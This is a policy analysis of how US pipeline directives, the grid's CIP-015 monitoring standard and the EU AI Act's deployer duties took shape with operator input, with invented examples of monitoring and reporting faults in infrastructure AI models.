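TSA issued the first directive on 27 May 2021. Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021) reports that it applied to about 100 operators. They had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator who was always available, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days. That July, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the guidelines lacked key protective strategies. A company could therefore have reported no gaps while lacking important defences.

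The second directive, issued on 19 July 2021, was much more detailed. It required specific protective measures, a response plan and a yearly third-party review of each operator's network design. TSA initially kept the text from the public. Unnamed sources cited in a press article, which was reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, said that one measure was to change all passwords and that deadlines ranged from 60 to 365 days. Operators could propose alternatives for TSA to review.

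### What operators objected to

The table compares three of the 2021 obligations with what replaced them. Most of the dates and changes come from *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department.

| Subject | 2021 obligation | Replacement | How objections reached TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Install within fixed time limits | New limits for IT systems (December 2021), then "timely" patching according to risk (July 2022) | Industry input |
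| Passwords | Change all of them | Prevent unauthorised access to critical systems (July 2022) | Requests for workarounds and more time |
| Incident reports | Report within 12 hours | Report within 24 hours (May 2022) | Discussions with industry |

DHS does not describe the industry's objection to the patching limits. The December 2021 change applied to IT systems, which are usually easier to restart than plant systems. Plant updates have to wait for an outage, so a deadline could force an operator to either stop the gas or break the rule. Operators may still have had reason to object to limits on IT systems, because TSA notes that companies sometimes use office systems to direct their industrial operations. A faulty update to scheduling software could delay deliveries even if the pipeline equipment were unaffected.

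Changing every password is routine in an office but risky in a plant, where the password for an old controller may also be stored in each program that connects to it. A careless change could cut the controller off from the control room. According to a May 2022 Politico report cited by SecurityWeek, such difficulties led many pipeline organisations to ask for workarounds and more time, and their requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

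Those requests were probably valuable feedback despite the workload, because an operator that asks for an exception has to identify the equipment and explain why the instruction does not suit it. If 30 operators ask for the same exception, the instruction is probably flawed. TSA also used operators' submissions under the 2021 directive when it wrote the 2022 version, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022).

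TSA changed the reporting deadline in a different way, keeping a fixed limit but doubling it from 12 hours to 24. DHS says TSA decided this after talking to the industry and consulting CISA, and that the change brought pipelines into line with railways and aviation. A company that operates in several of these sectors could then use one reporting procedure, but CISA might hear of an attack 12 hours later than before.

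Because TSA used its emergency power, it did not have to collect objections in a public file, so outsiders cannot check which operators complained about a rule or what evidence they gave. When TSA began work on a permanent rule in November 2022, it did invite public comments, and 35 commenters raised almost 600 specific issues. It had also changed how it prepared directives. Before issuing similar requirements for railways in October 2022, it sent the industry a draft and held technical meetings with the industry's cybersecurity experts.

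### The plan that replaced the instructions

TSA (2022) announced the performance-based version on 21 July 2022. It requires operators to achieve four results:

- Separate networks so that OT can keep running safely if an intruder compromises the IT systems.
- Prevent unauthorised access to critical systems.
- Monitor continuously for threats and correct anomalies.
- Patch in a timely manner, using a method based on risk.

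Each operator writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan describing how it will achieve these results, and TSA has to approve it. Dragos' *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive* explains that operators had 90 days to submit a draft. They then negotiated the final version with TSA, including any alternative measures and the timetable.

Suppose a vendor publishes a patch in March for a controller that the operator can't stop until September. A 30-day limit would put the operator in breach from April. Under the 2022 directive, the operator could promise in its plan to block the controller's connections to the office network, restrict access to two named engineers, watch its traffic and install the patch during the September shutdown. TSA would then have to decide whether those precautions are good enough for six months, which is much harder than checking whether the operator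 met a deadline.

Operators also have to show that their measures work by running a Cybersecurity Assessment Program and sending TSA a plan each year for testing their defences. TSA gives penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and red-team exercises as examples. By 2024, the programme had to include a review of the network's design at least every two years. Operators also had to report their results annually to TSA and their own senior managers, and rehearse at least two objectives of their incident response plan each year.

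The directive is only partly performance-based, because TSA lets operators choose their defences but still sets fixed intervals for testing some of them.

### Expiry and renewal

Directives are "intended to be temporary measures" and usually last a year, TSA's Scott Gorton says in Industrial Cyber's *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity*. TSA evaluates how operators have carried out a directive and changes it where necessary. The second directive has gone through these versions:

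| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021-02 | July 2021 | Detailed instructions |
| 2021-02B | December 2021 | New time limits for patching IT systems |
| 2021-02C | July 2022 | Required results, with plans that TSA approves |
| 2021-02D | July 2023 | Operators must test and evaluate their plans |
| 2021-02E | July 2024 | Renewal with revisions; TSA-approved plans continue |
| 2021-02F | May 2025 | Further renewal; required results continue |

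TSA (2023) describes the July 2023 change as a move from developing plans to testing them. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) has its revised passages in bold, according to its cover memo, which makes it easier for operators to see what has changed. The date of the latest version comes from Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

If a rule has an expiry date, officials must regularly decide whether it is still worth keeping, and operators know when to present their evidence, but officials can still renew the rule without improving it. When the oversight board ratified the 2022 version, it allowed TSA to extend the directive without a new vote if TSA changed only the expiry date, found that conditions justified the extension, and documented its decision. Extending the directive unchanged was therefore less work than revising it, but TSA still revised the text in 2023.

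Repeated renewal may also make pipeline companies hesitate to spend several years rebuilding their networks for a rule that could change next summer. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would cover 115 pipeline operators as well as railways and some bus companies. It would keep the approved plans and add a yearly evaluation of each company's cybersecurity. TSA estimated that the rule would cost pipeline operators $580 million over ten years, or about $5 million each. The comment period ended on 5 February 2025, but the permanent rule had not replaced the directive when the renewed version took effect three months later.

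A permanent rule would remove the yearly deadline that has prompted these reviews. To keep the reviews going, TSA could commit to re-examining the rule every two years and publicly asking operators for evidence each time. Attackers' AI tools improved so quickly during 2026 that a review every ten years would be far too slow.

### What auditors found

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security audited the two 2021 directives (DHS OIG, 2023). The auditors concluded that the directives should strengthen operators' defences if operators implemented them, and that TSA had "considered and partially addressed" feedback when drafting them. But TSA had not ensured that every operator met the requirements on time. HSToday adds that TSA had not followed up on operators' assessments of their own defences because it lacked standard procedures and a formal tracking system.

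The audit covered the original directives, so TSA had trouble tracking compliance even when the rules were fixed instructions and deadlines, which are comparatively easy to check. Under the later, performance-based version, an inspector has to understand each operator's network, decide whether its plan would produce the required result, and then establish whether the operator followed the plan. Two operators may also use quite different defences, so the inspector cannot apply one checklist to both. The inspector general recommended a formal tracking system and a permanent rule.

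Auditors also criticised the substance of the rules. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* quotes a GAO finding from January 2024 that the directives did not align with leading practices on ransomware, even though TSA had introduced them because of a ransomware attack. The finding also shows the limits of operators' feedback, since operators can explain which instructions are impractical but have less reason to point out protections that the regulator forgot to require.

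### Did the objections improve the rule?

The argument for the revised rules is mainly practical. When many operators cannot follow an instruction, they request exceptions, and the officials who process those requests have less time for inspections. TSA concluded that its original instructions had prevented operators from adapting measures to their equipment and adopting better ones. The revised directive let them do both. Some companies that also run parts of the electricity grid could reuse measures they had already taken to meet grid standards. At a hearing reported by The Record, TSA officials acknowledged mistakes in the first directives and said that working more closely with the industry had corrected them.

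Critics could answer that operators obtained easier terms. Operators now have twice as long to report an incident, must review their networks every two years instead of every year, and must patch in a "timely" manner, which is open to interpretation. They also identify their own critical systems. TSA defines these as systems whose compromise could disrupt operations, but what counts as disruption depends partly on what each operator considers necessary for its business. A company that wanted to save money could list only a few systems, and TSA would need to know the company's network well to notice the omissions.

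The revision probably improved the rules on passwords and patches, since a deadline that endangers a running process is a bad security rule. But the evidence that it made pipelines safer is weak. TSA designed the directives and the industry asked for the changes, so praise from either is not independent. A better test would compare the same operators before and after the revision, for example by measuring how long known flaws stayed open on critical systems and how often testers crossed from IT into OT. Reports from the assessment programme could supply some of these figures if TSA collected them in a consistent form.

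TSA did not accept every objection, and some operators were still unhappy. The Record reports that representatives of gas and railway industry groups blamed TSA for the early confusion and for duplicating other regulators' rules. In their comments on the permanent rule, companies generally opposed mandatory third-party assessors, which they said would shift costs from the government to them. TSA's proposal is a compromise that lets a company assign or hire its assessors, as long as they have no personal financial interest in the results.

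### An AI obligation written both ways

TSA's 2024 proposal mentions AI as a tool for attackers, quoting a DHS assessment that attackers had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets including pipelines. The summary of the proposal's main provisions contains nothing specific to AI models that operators use, but TSA's definition of a critical system is broad enough to include such a model if tampering with it could stop the flow of oil or gas.

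In an invented example, not taken from any TSA rule, a pipeline company uses a model to estimate from pressure and flow readings whether the pipeline is leaking. Control-room staff shut the pipeline when the model raises an alarm. A regulator could tell the company to "retest the model every 90 days" or to "detect and contain unsafe model changes".

| | Retest every 90 days | Detect and contain unsafe changes |
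|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the operator | Dated results, the model version, the test data and the pass mark | A definition of "unsafe", a log of all changes, results of detection tests, and the time needed to restore the approved version |
| What the inspector does | Checks the dates and results | Judges whether the definition and tests are realistic |
| What can go wrong | An unsafe version runs between tests | The monitoring misses a type of change that nobody tested |
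| A likely objection | The company cannot arrange a proper test four times a year | A small company has nobody who can design the monitoring |

The 90-day rule is easy to enforce, but it works poorly with frequent updates. If the vendor releases a new version every 30 days, the company can comply while testing only one of the three versions it runs in each 90-day period.

The second rule covers every version but needs much more evidence. The company first has to define an unsafe change, for example as any update that makes the model miss more than two of 40 recorded leaks. It could then make 20 harmful changes to a test copy of the model over a year and count how many its monitoring detects. Even if the monitoring detected all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident only that it would detect at least 86% of changes like those in the test. To show that the company can contain an unsafe change,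 staff would have to restore the approved version within a set time, such as an hour, while the pipeline ran safely without the model.

A sensible regulator would combine the two approaches, as TSA did when it kept fixed intervals for some tests. It could require operators to detect and contain unsafe changes, test each new version before it enters service, and repeat the test at least once a year in case the pipeline itself has changed. An operator that could not meet a requirement would propose an alternative in its plan. The regulator should record each request in a common format, listing the equipment, the reason and the proposed alternative, so that it can tell whether the problem is an unusual pipeline or a badly written rule.

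## The US grid's network-monitoring standard: rules drafted with operators

TSA issued its first pipeline directives quickly and heard many of the objections afterwards. In the electricity sector, operators help draft cybersecurity requirements and vote on them before the regulator approves them. CIP-015, a standard for monitoring traffic inside grid control networks, is a good test of this arrangement. Operators rejected the standard twice and got a protection removed that the regulator wanted. Two years later, the industry voted to restore that protection.

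### Looking inside the perimeter

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which customers installed because they trusted the vendor. US grid rules required operators to monitor the electronic security perimeter, the logical border around a group of control systems, but not the traffic between machines inside it. An intruder who arrived in a trusted update could therefore move from one machine to the next unobserved. NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)* cites SolarWinds as an example of the attacks that the existing standards could not stop. A vendor's update to an AI model enters a control centre by the same route.

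The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate electricity network, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body certified by FERC, writes and enforces the reliability standards. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (January 2023) ordered NERC to require operators to collect traffic inside the network perimeter, detect anything unusual in it and analyse what they find.

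NERC ranks control systems as high, medium or low impact by the risk they pose to the grid. The order covers all high-impact systems and any medium-impact system that a computer outside the perimeter can reach over a two-way connection. FERC estimates in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), its decision approving the standard, that about 400 of the 1,636 US organisations under NERC's cybersecurity standards will have extra paperwork.

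Low-impact systems are exempt. One commenter called this a moderate risk, but NERC's drafting team replied that FERC's order had set the scope. Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards* reports that FERC also told NERC to study whether systems outside that scope could be monitored. RTO Insider reports that NERC advised against extending the requirements to them.

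### From SolarWinds to a compliance date

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds compromise becomes public | December 2020 | |
| FERC proposes a monitoring requirement | January 2022 | 13 |
| FERC orders NERC to write it | 19 January 2023 | 12 |
| NERC publishes the first draft | 14 December 2023 | 11 |
| Final industry ballot closes | 30 April 2024 | 4.5 |
| NERC files the standard with FERC | 24 June 2024 | 2 |
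| FERC approves it | 26 June 2025 | 12 |
| Control centres must comply | 1 October 2028 | 39 |
| Other covered sites must comply | 1 October 2030 | 24 |

The date of FERC's proposal comes from the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, and the drafting dates come from NERC. The compliance dates are calculated from FERC's approval, which took effect on 2 September 2025. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) requires control centres to comply from the first calendar quarter after a further 36 months. Other sites, such as substations, have two more years.

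The whole process will therefore take nearly eight years for control centres and nearly ten for the other sites. Public drafting and voting took only four and a half months. Operators have more than half of the ten years to buy, install and adjust the equipment. NERC justified the 36 months for control centres partly by the small number of vendors and the need for testing, and the extra 24 months for other sites by the difficulty of planning and budgeting for monitoring there. Utilities that install the equipment early may qualify for a financial incentive through the rates they charge.

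### How NERC writes a standard

A project starts with a standard authorisation request, which describes the problem and sets the scope of the work. For CIP-015, NERC's *Comment Report* (2023) records 37 sets of responses to the request, from about 88 companies. NERC's Standards Committee accepted the request in August 2023. A drafting team, mostly industry specialists, then wrote the text and published it for comment and a vote.

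Each voter belongs to one of ten segments. Most segments consist of companies in the electricity business, such as transmission owners, generators and marketers, but large and small electricity users, government bodies and regional reliability organisations have their own. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment and averages the shares, so that a large segment can't outvote the rest through size alone. A draft needs an average of two-thirds to pass. If 20% of 200 transmission owners and all ten voters in another segment approve a draft, the average across the two segments is 60%, although fewer than a quarter of the individual voters said yes. Segments with fewer than ten voters count for less.

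If a draft fails, the team revises and resubmits it. A draft that passes goes to a final ballot, then to NERC's board, and then to FERC, which can approve it and order further changes.

The first CIP-015 ballot, in January 2024, received 15% approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024). The second reached 48.52% in March, according to Ampere Industrial Security's *CIP-015*, and the third passed in April. A low first vote is not unusual; another standard with a FERC deadline started at 18.69%, according to NERC's *Board Open Meeting Agenda Package*. Companies probably treat the first ballot partly as a negotiation, since a no vote with comments gives the drafting team a reason to make changes.

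The team had little time to make the changes. NERC normally allows 45 days for comments and a ballot, but its Standards Committee granted waivers so that the project could meet FERC's deadline of July 2024. The comment periods shrank from 35 days to 21 and then to 13. A small utility with one compliance officer would have struggled to read a revised standard, consult its engineers and respond in that time.

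### What the operators' comments changed

FERC had told NERC to address operators' need for a baseline of their network traffic, and the first draft put the word "baseline" in the requirement itself. This caused concern because another standard, CIP-010, already uses the word for a record of installed software. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024), the drafting team moved the word into the measures, which give examples of how an operator can show compliance, also to avoid ruling out future technologies. The approved requirement, which FERC accepted, tells operators to detect anomalous network activity and lets them choose the method.

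The change is sensible because vendors detect anomalies in different ways, and some of their methods may not use a conventional baseline. But the revised requirement, like TSA's required results, is harder to audit than a fixed instruction, because an inspector has to judge whether a vendor's proprietary detector works. The requirement sets no minimum share of attacks the detector must catch.

Operators also choose which parts of the network to monitor. The first draft included the phrase "100 percent coverage is not required", which some commenters found too subjective. After two rounds of comments, the team settled on requiring operators to select data feeds "using a risk-based rationale", which they can document for auditors. NERC's April *Consideration of Comments* (2024) gives the final wording.

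The team also decided not to require continuous monitoring. NERC's last *Consideration of Comments* (2024) explains that the team did not want it to count as a violation when an operator pauses monitoring to replace equipment or when the equipment fails. An official who does not run a control centre could easily overlook this practical problem. However, a limit on the length of a pause would have met the same concern and let auditors determine when a broken monitor becomes a violation.

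### The protection that FERC restored

The largest dispute was about access systems, the computers that control or record who can log in to the control systems or enter the site. One example is a virtual private network that engineers use to connect from home. The first draft covered access systems both inside and outside the electronic security perimeter, and most comments about the standard's scope concerned those outside. In February 2024 the drafting team unanimously removed those systems, saying the record did not support including them.

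When FERC approved the standard in June 2025, it ordered NERC to extend monitoring to access systems outside the network perimeter and file the revision within 12 months of the approval taking effect. An intruder who takes over an access system can enter the perimeter looking like a trusted user, and monitoring only the inside would miss this route.

Five trade associations had opposed the extension, including the American Public Power Association (2024). FERC summarises their arguments and its replies:

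| Trade associations' argument | FERC's reply |
|---|---|
| Operators should spend limited money and staff on the most critical networks | The benefits outweigh the costs, because access systems are valuable targets |
| Systems that only monitor access are less risky than those that control it | A compromised monitoring system gives an intruder information needed to get in |
| Extra tools will produce false alarms and tire staff | Operators can set alert thresholds and baselines to reduce them |
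| NERC should first study whether the threat is real | Government warnings and incident reports already establish it |

FERC has the better case on the threat. It cites an exercise in which CISA's testers used an access system to move through an organisation's network undetected. It also notes that two of the three incidents involving the main power grid in NERC's annual cybersecurity report were attempts to compromise access systems outside the perimeter. Three incidents are few, but the operators had offered no comparable evidence that the threat was small.

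FERC's answer on false alarms is weaker. A higher threshold reduces alarms but can also let attacks go undetected, much as a longer wait did in the water-plant detector DAICS. The standard's three main requirements do not include testing operators' settings against simulated attacks.

The operators were only partly to blame for the omission. FERC's 2023 order applied to the "CIP-networked environment", a term FERC had not defined, and gave the electronic security perimeter as an example of a zone to monitor. NERC could reasonably read this as requiring monitoring only inside the perimeter. By late 2024 NERC supported extending monitoring beyond the perimeter, and FERC explained the term when it approved the standard. Even then, trade associations asked FERC, in the American Public Power Association's *Request for Clarification on INSM* (2025), to confirm that the extension did not cover traffic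 between ordinary corporate computers and certain access systems.

The revised standard, CIP-015-2, passed its final ballot on 5 March 2026, according to Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready*. Nozomi sells network monitoring, so it benefits from wider requirements, but it has little reason to misreport a public vote. The industry approved the wider scope about two years after the drafting team removed it.

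### What the data would reveal about an AI model

CIP-015 requires operators to monitor connections, devices and network communications, keep the data on anomalous activity, and protect that data from tampering. None of these three requirements mentions AI. In *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, Jason Georgoulis, an analyst at the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes the aim as finding "adversarial activity" in trusted zones. The table shows what the monitoring could reveal about a hypothetical model that a control centre uses to forecast demand and recommend which power plants to start. Its entries are inferred from the requirements.

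| Event | Would network monitoring reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An update makes the model contact a new cloud service | Probably, if the operator monitors that connection |
| An intruder copies an altered model onto the server over the network | Possibly, as an unusual transfer |
| An engineer installs a badly retrained model from a portable drive | No |
| The model starts to underestimate evening demand by 5% | No |

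In the last case, the same server sends a forecast of the same size to the same screen at the same time as before, but the number is wrong. The operator can discover this only by comparing forecasts with actual demand. FERC had wanted operators to detect unauthorised software as well as unauthorised connections, but the final text does not list software. The drafting team reasoned that network data would cover it. That is true of software that communicates unusually, but a faulty model may communicate normally.

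The rules on keeping data also limit how useful the data is for investigating a model. Operators must keep data on anomalous activity at least until they have dealt with it. They do not have to keep detailed records of other traffic, and they can delete an alert's data once they have judged the alert false. If the control centre discovers in June that its forecasts have been too low since February, the network records from February may be gone. The centre therefore needs a separate log of the model's inputs, outputs and version. It should also keep a count of false alerts, which takes almost no storage and would show whether the detector was losing accuracy.

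CIP-010, the standard with the software baseline, is more relevant to a retrained model. If a vendor supplies the model as a new software version, the installed software no longer matches the baseline, and the operator has to handle the update as a change. But retraining may change only a file of learned values and not the software version, and an operator could then reasonably conclude that its baseline was still correct. Adding the model's version and last training date to the baseline would close this gap. It would still not show whether the new model's forecasts were accurate, because CIP-010 is a security standard and does not test accuracy.

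### Too slow, or too close to the industry?

At the pace of CIP-015, an order in January 2027 to monitor AI models would not bind control centres until autumn 2032. NERC also has a backlog, with 82 FERC directives outstanding in November 2024. By comparison, TSA replaced its faulty pipeline instructions in one year. Attackers would have more capable AI models well before 2032. Even at AISI's older, slower estimate, the models' cyber time horizon would grow 23-fold in the three years allowed for installation alone.

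Taking the vote away from operators would save little of this time. The three drafts took less than five months, while FERC took a year to approve the result and operators have more than three years to comply. NERC's board can also accelerate a standard, and used that power for the first time in August 2024, RTO Insider reports. To take effect faster, an AI standard would mostly need shorter installation periods, perhaps with the simplest duties due first. An operator could start logging model versions within months, even if it needed years to install new sensors.

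The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. Companies that have to pay for a requirement can vote against it until the drafting team narrows it, as happened with the access systems. FERC was able to notice and correct that omission because it could compare the standard with its own order. An order about AI models would be harder to enforce this way, since methods of monitoring them are still immature and FERC might not know what was missing. The order would at least need to define which models it covers, to avoid two years of argument about its scope.

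The main argument for letting operators write the rules is that the rules will work on live equipment. The allowance for maintenance pauses is a good example, but it is still a prediction that the standard as a whole will work, because no control centre has to comply before October 2028. The first useful evidence will be how many alerts the monitoring produces, how many matter, and how often test intruders get past it.

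Operators' comments persuaded the drafting team to leave access systems out of CIP-015, but their reports of attempted attacks on such systems helped FERC justify putting them back. FERC rejected the claim that wider monitoring would be costly and inefficient, partly because the trade associations had provided no evidence for it. Results from a month's trial at a few utilities, counting alerts and staff hours with and without the extra systems, would have been much harder to reject.

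## The EU AI Act: operators' legal duty to inform providers

TSA and FERC heard from operators mainly while they were writing or revising rules. The European Union's AI Act instead requires infrastructure operators to monitor a high-risk AI system for as long as they use it and to tell its provider about problems. This duty is already law but does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses discussed here.

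The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a water utility, the "deployer". The "provider" is the company that places the system on the market under its own name, usually the vendor, even if another developer built the model. Confusingly, the Act uses "operator" for all of these companies.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This scope is much narrower than that of the sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors.

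Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. The recital gives no reason, but the exclusion fits a distinction between equipment that prevents physical harm and software that protects a network. This distinction is less useful in a pumping station than in an office, because an intruder in the station's network can burst a pipe.

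The Omnibus clarified that a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second criterion, the consequences of failure, can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

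The European Commission explains how it interprets Annex III in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft requires the deployer to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on protecting essential services, a condition that Annex III does not state. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk in a city whose water operator is designated but exempt in a small town whose operator is not. Operators need not tell vendors that they have been designated, so a vendor may not know which rules apply to its product. An operator can avoid this problem by requiring high-risk compliance in its procurement documents. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

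### A pump controller, a generator model and an intrusion detector

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an online help service, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk in its draft examples for each sector. A pump controller that detects dangerous pressure and stops the pump is therefore probably high-risk if the utility is a designated critical entity. A model that only moves pumping to hours when electricity is cheap is probably exempt, unless its mistakes could burst a water main.

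The generator maintenance model is probably exempt. The Commission's draft excludes a similar tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. But the draft counts a system as a safety component if it detects maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure when ignored. The exemption would be much harder to defend if an operator removed its ordinary temperature and vibration alarms because it trusted the model.

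An intrusion detector that only monitors network traffic is exempt. One that reads plant sensors, as DAICS does at the water-treatment plant, is harder to classify because it can detect faults as well as attacks. The draft examples do not resolve this. Detecting anomalies in electricity-grid data is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, and exempt in another, where staff check the anomalies. Control-room staff might check an alert and also use it to make such a decision, so both examples could apply.

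A vendor that wants fewer obligations therefore has a reason to sell its detector purely as a cybersecurity product. If the detector later began to flag most normal readings, as some did in the tests by Shi and colleagues, the operator would have no duty under Article 26 to tell anyone.

### What the operator has to tell the provider

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The market surveillance authority in the table is the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI products.

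| What the operator finds | Whom it has to tell | What else it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant performance data | The provider | Keep monitoring according to the instructions |
| Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | The provider or distributor, and the authority, without undue delay | Suspend use |
| A serious incident | The provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority | If it cannot reach the provider, follow the provider's reporting rules itself |

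The duty to inform providers covers some near misses. If the model misjudges a pressure reading and staff stop the pump just before damage occurs, the utility may still have reason to think the model is a risk. It would then have to suspend the model, so it needs another way to run the pumps.

The operator monitors the system according to the provider's instructions, so poor instructions can lead to poor monitoring. If the instructions for a pump controller only describe how to check that it is switched on, a utility could follow them and never notice that the model misses most leaks. The operator also has to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, so it may have none if they are stored in the vendor's cloud.

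Operators may also overlook the duty. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act reports that many deployers think these duties are the vendor's job.

### What the provider does with the data

Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must be good enough to show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. This could partly solve the small-numbers problem in the generator example, because the provider can pool results from all its customers. But the article says only that deployers "may" provide such data, so a contract still needs to specify what they send and how often.

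The provider has to follow a written monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the infrastructure duties begin. Providers can now adapt their plans more freely to their products, but their results may not be comparable. A water utility choosing between two vendors could therefore ask both to report the share of confirmed pipe bursts that their models detected.

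The provider may also need information from the model's developer. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, so a provider can no longer easily excuse a failure to share information by saying that the developer gave it none. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt from the duty.

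### Serious incidents and the two-day deadline

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also outer limits, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

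- 15 days for most serious incidents.
- 10 days if someone has died.
- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law that harms people's collective interests.

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could notice that the same controller had failed in three countries.

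Whether a disruption counts as a serious incident can depend on the meaning of "irreversible". If a utility loses its pumps for four days and then restores them, the disruption is clearly serious, but a vendor could argue that it was reversible. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the definition of a serious incident for its vague and undefined terms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also notes that the threshold is hard to apply uniformly. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a draft that tries to clarify such terms.

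The exception for equivalent reporting laws leaves a larger gap. Under Article 73, a provider of an Annex III system that is already subject to such a law has to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft treats NIS2, the EU's network-security directive, as equivalent for critical infrastructure. NIS2 applies to every designated critical entity, so if the Commission applied the exception to the whole sector, the two-day deadline would cover hardly any infrastructure incidents.

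The wording of Article 73 is narrower, because its exception applies only if the provider is subject to the equivalent law. A water utility may be subject to NIS2 while the small firm that supplied its pump model is not. On that reading, the firm would still have two days to report. The final guidance should settle this, because providers and utilities could otherwise each assume that the other has to report.

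### Article 15 and models that change

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which gives the operator an initial baseline. An inspector has to make much the same judgement as under TSA's performance-based directive, because "appropriate" is not a numerical threshold.

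The Omnibus confirmed that a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act. For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the provider does this without an outside examiner. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

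Suppose the pump vendor's original assessment allows monthly retraining, provided that each new version detects at least 38 of 40 recorded bursts. The vendor doesn't need a new assessment to release a version that detects 39. It does need a new assessment if it later adds an unplanned cloud diagnosis service that weakens the controller's security. If the utility's own engineers make such a change, the utility becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes to the utility and give it technical access for testing.

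The arrangement gives a vendor a reason to define planned changes broadly. A plan that allowed "updates to improve performance" would cover almost any change, so a buyer should ask for numerical limits.

Drift alone does not require a new assessment either, because nobody has modified the system. If the utility replaces its pumps and the model begins to miss bursts, the provider can discover this only through its monitoring under Article 72. Better attack tools could also make an unchanged model too weak to meet Article 15. A provider that monitored only accuracy would miss this weakness, so its monitoring plan should include repeated security tests.

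### A burst main in March 2028

In this invented incident, a designated water utility puts a new high-risk pump controller into service in January 2028. At 08:00 on Monday 6 March, staff discover that a main has burst and wrecked a pumping station. An intruder had fed the controller false readings, so its model rated the pressure as normal all night. The station will take months to rebuild, and the utility treats the disruption as serious and irreversible.

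The utility calls the vendor at once. It must also report under NIS2, which requires an early warning to the national cybersecurity team or authority within 24 hours of the utility becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The table gives the latest time for each step.

| Latest time | Who acts | What they do | Law |
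|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Utility | Tells the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26 |
| 7 March, 08:00 | Utility | Sends an early warning | NIS2 |
| 8 March | Vendor | Reports the serious incident, unless the exception applies | AI Act, Article 73 |
| 9 March, 08:00 | Utility | Sends a notification with an initial assessment | NIS2 |
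| 15 March | Market surveillance authority | Takes measures, if the vendor reported on 8 March | AI Act, Article 73 |
| 9 April | Utility | Sends its final report | NIS2 |

If someone had died but the disruption had been reversible, the vendor would have had until 16 March. If the burst had caused serious property damage but no death or irreversible disruption, the deadline would have been 21 March. If the utility waits a day before it calls, it is unclear whether the vendor's two days run from the vendor's discovery or the utility's, so a cautious vendor would count from the earlier time.

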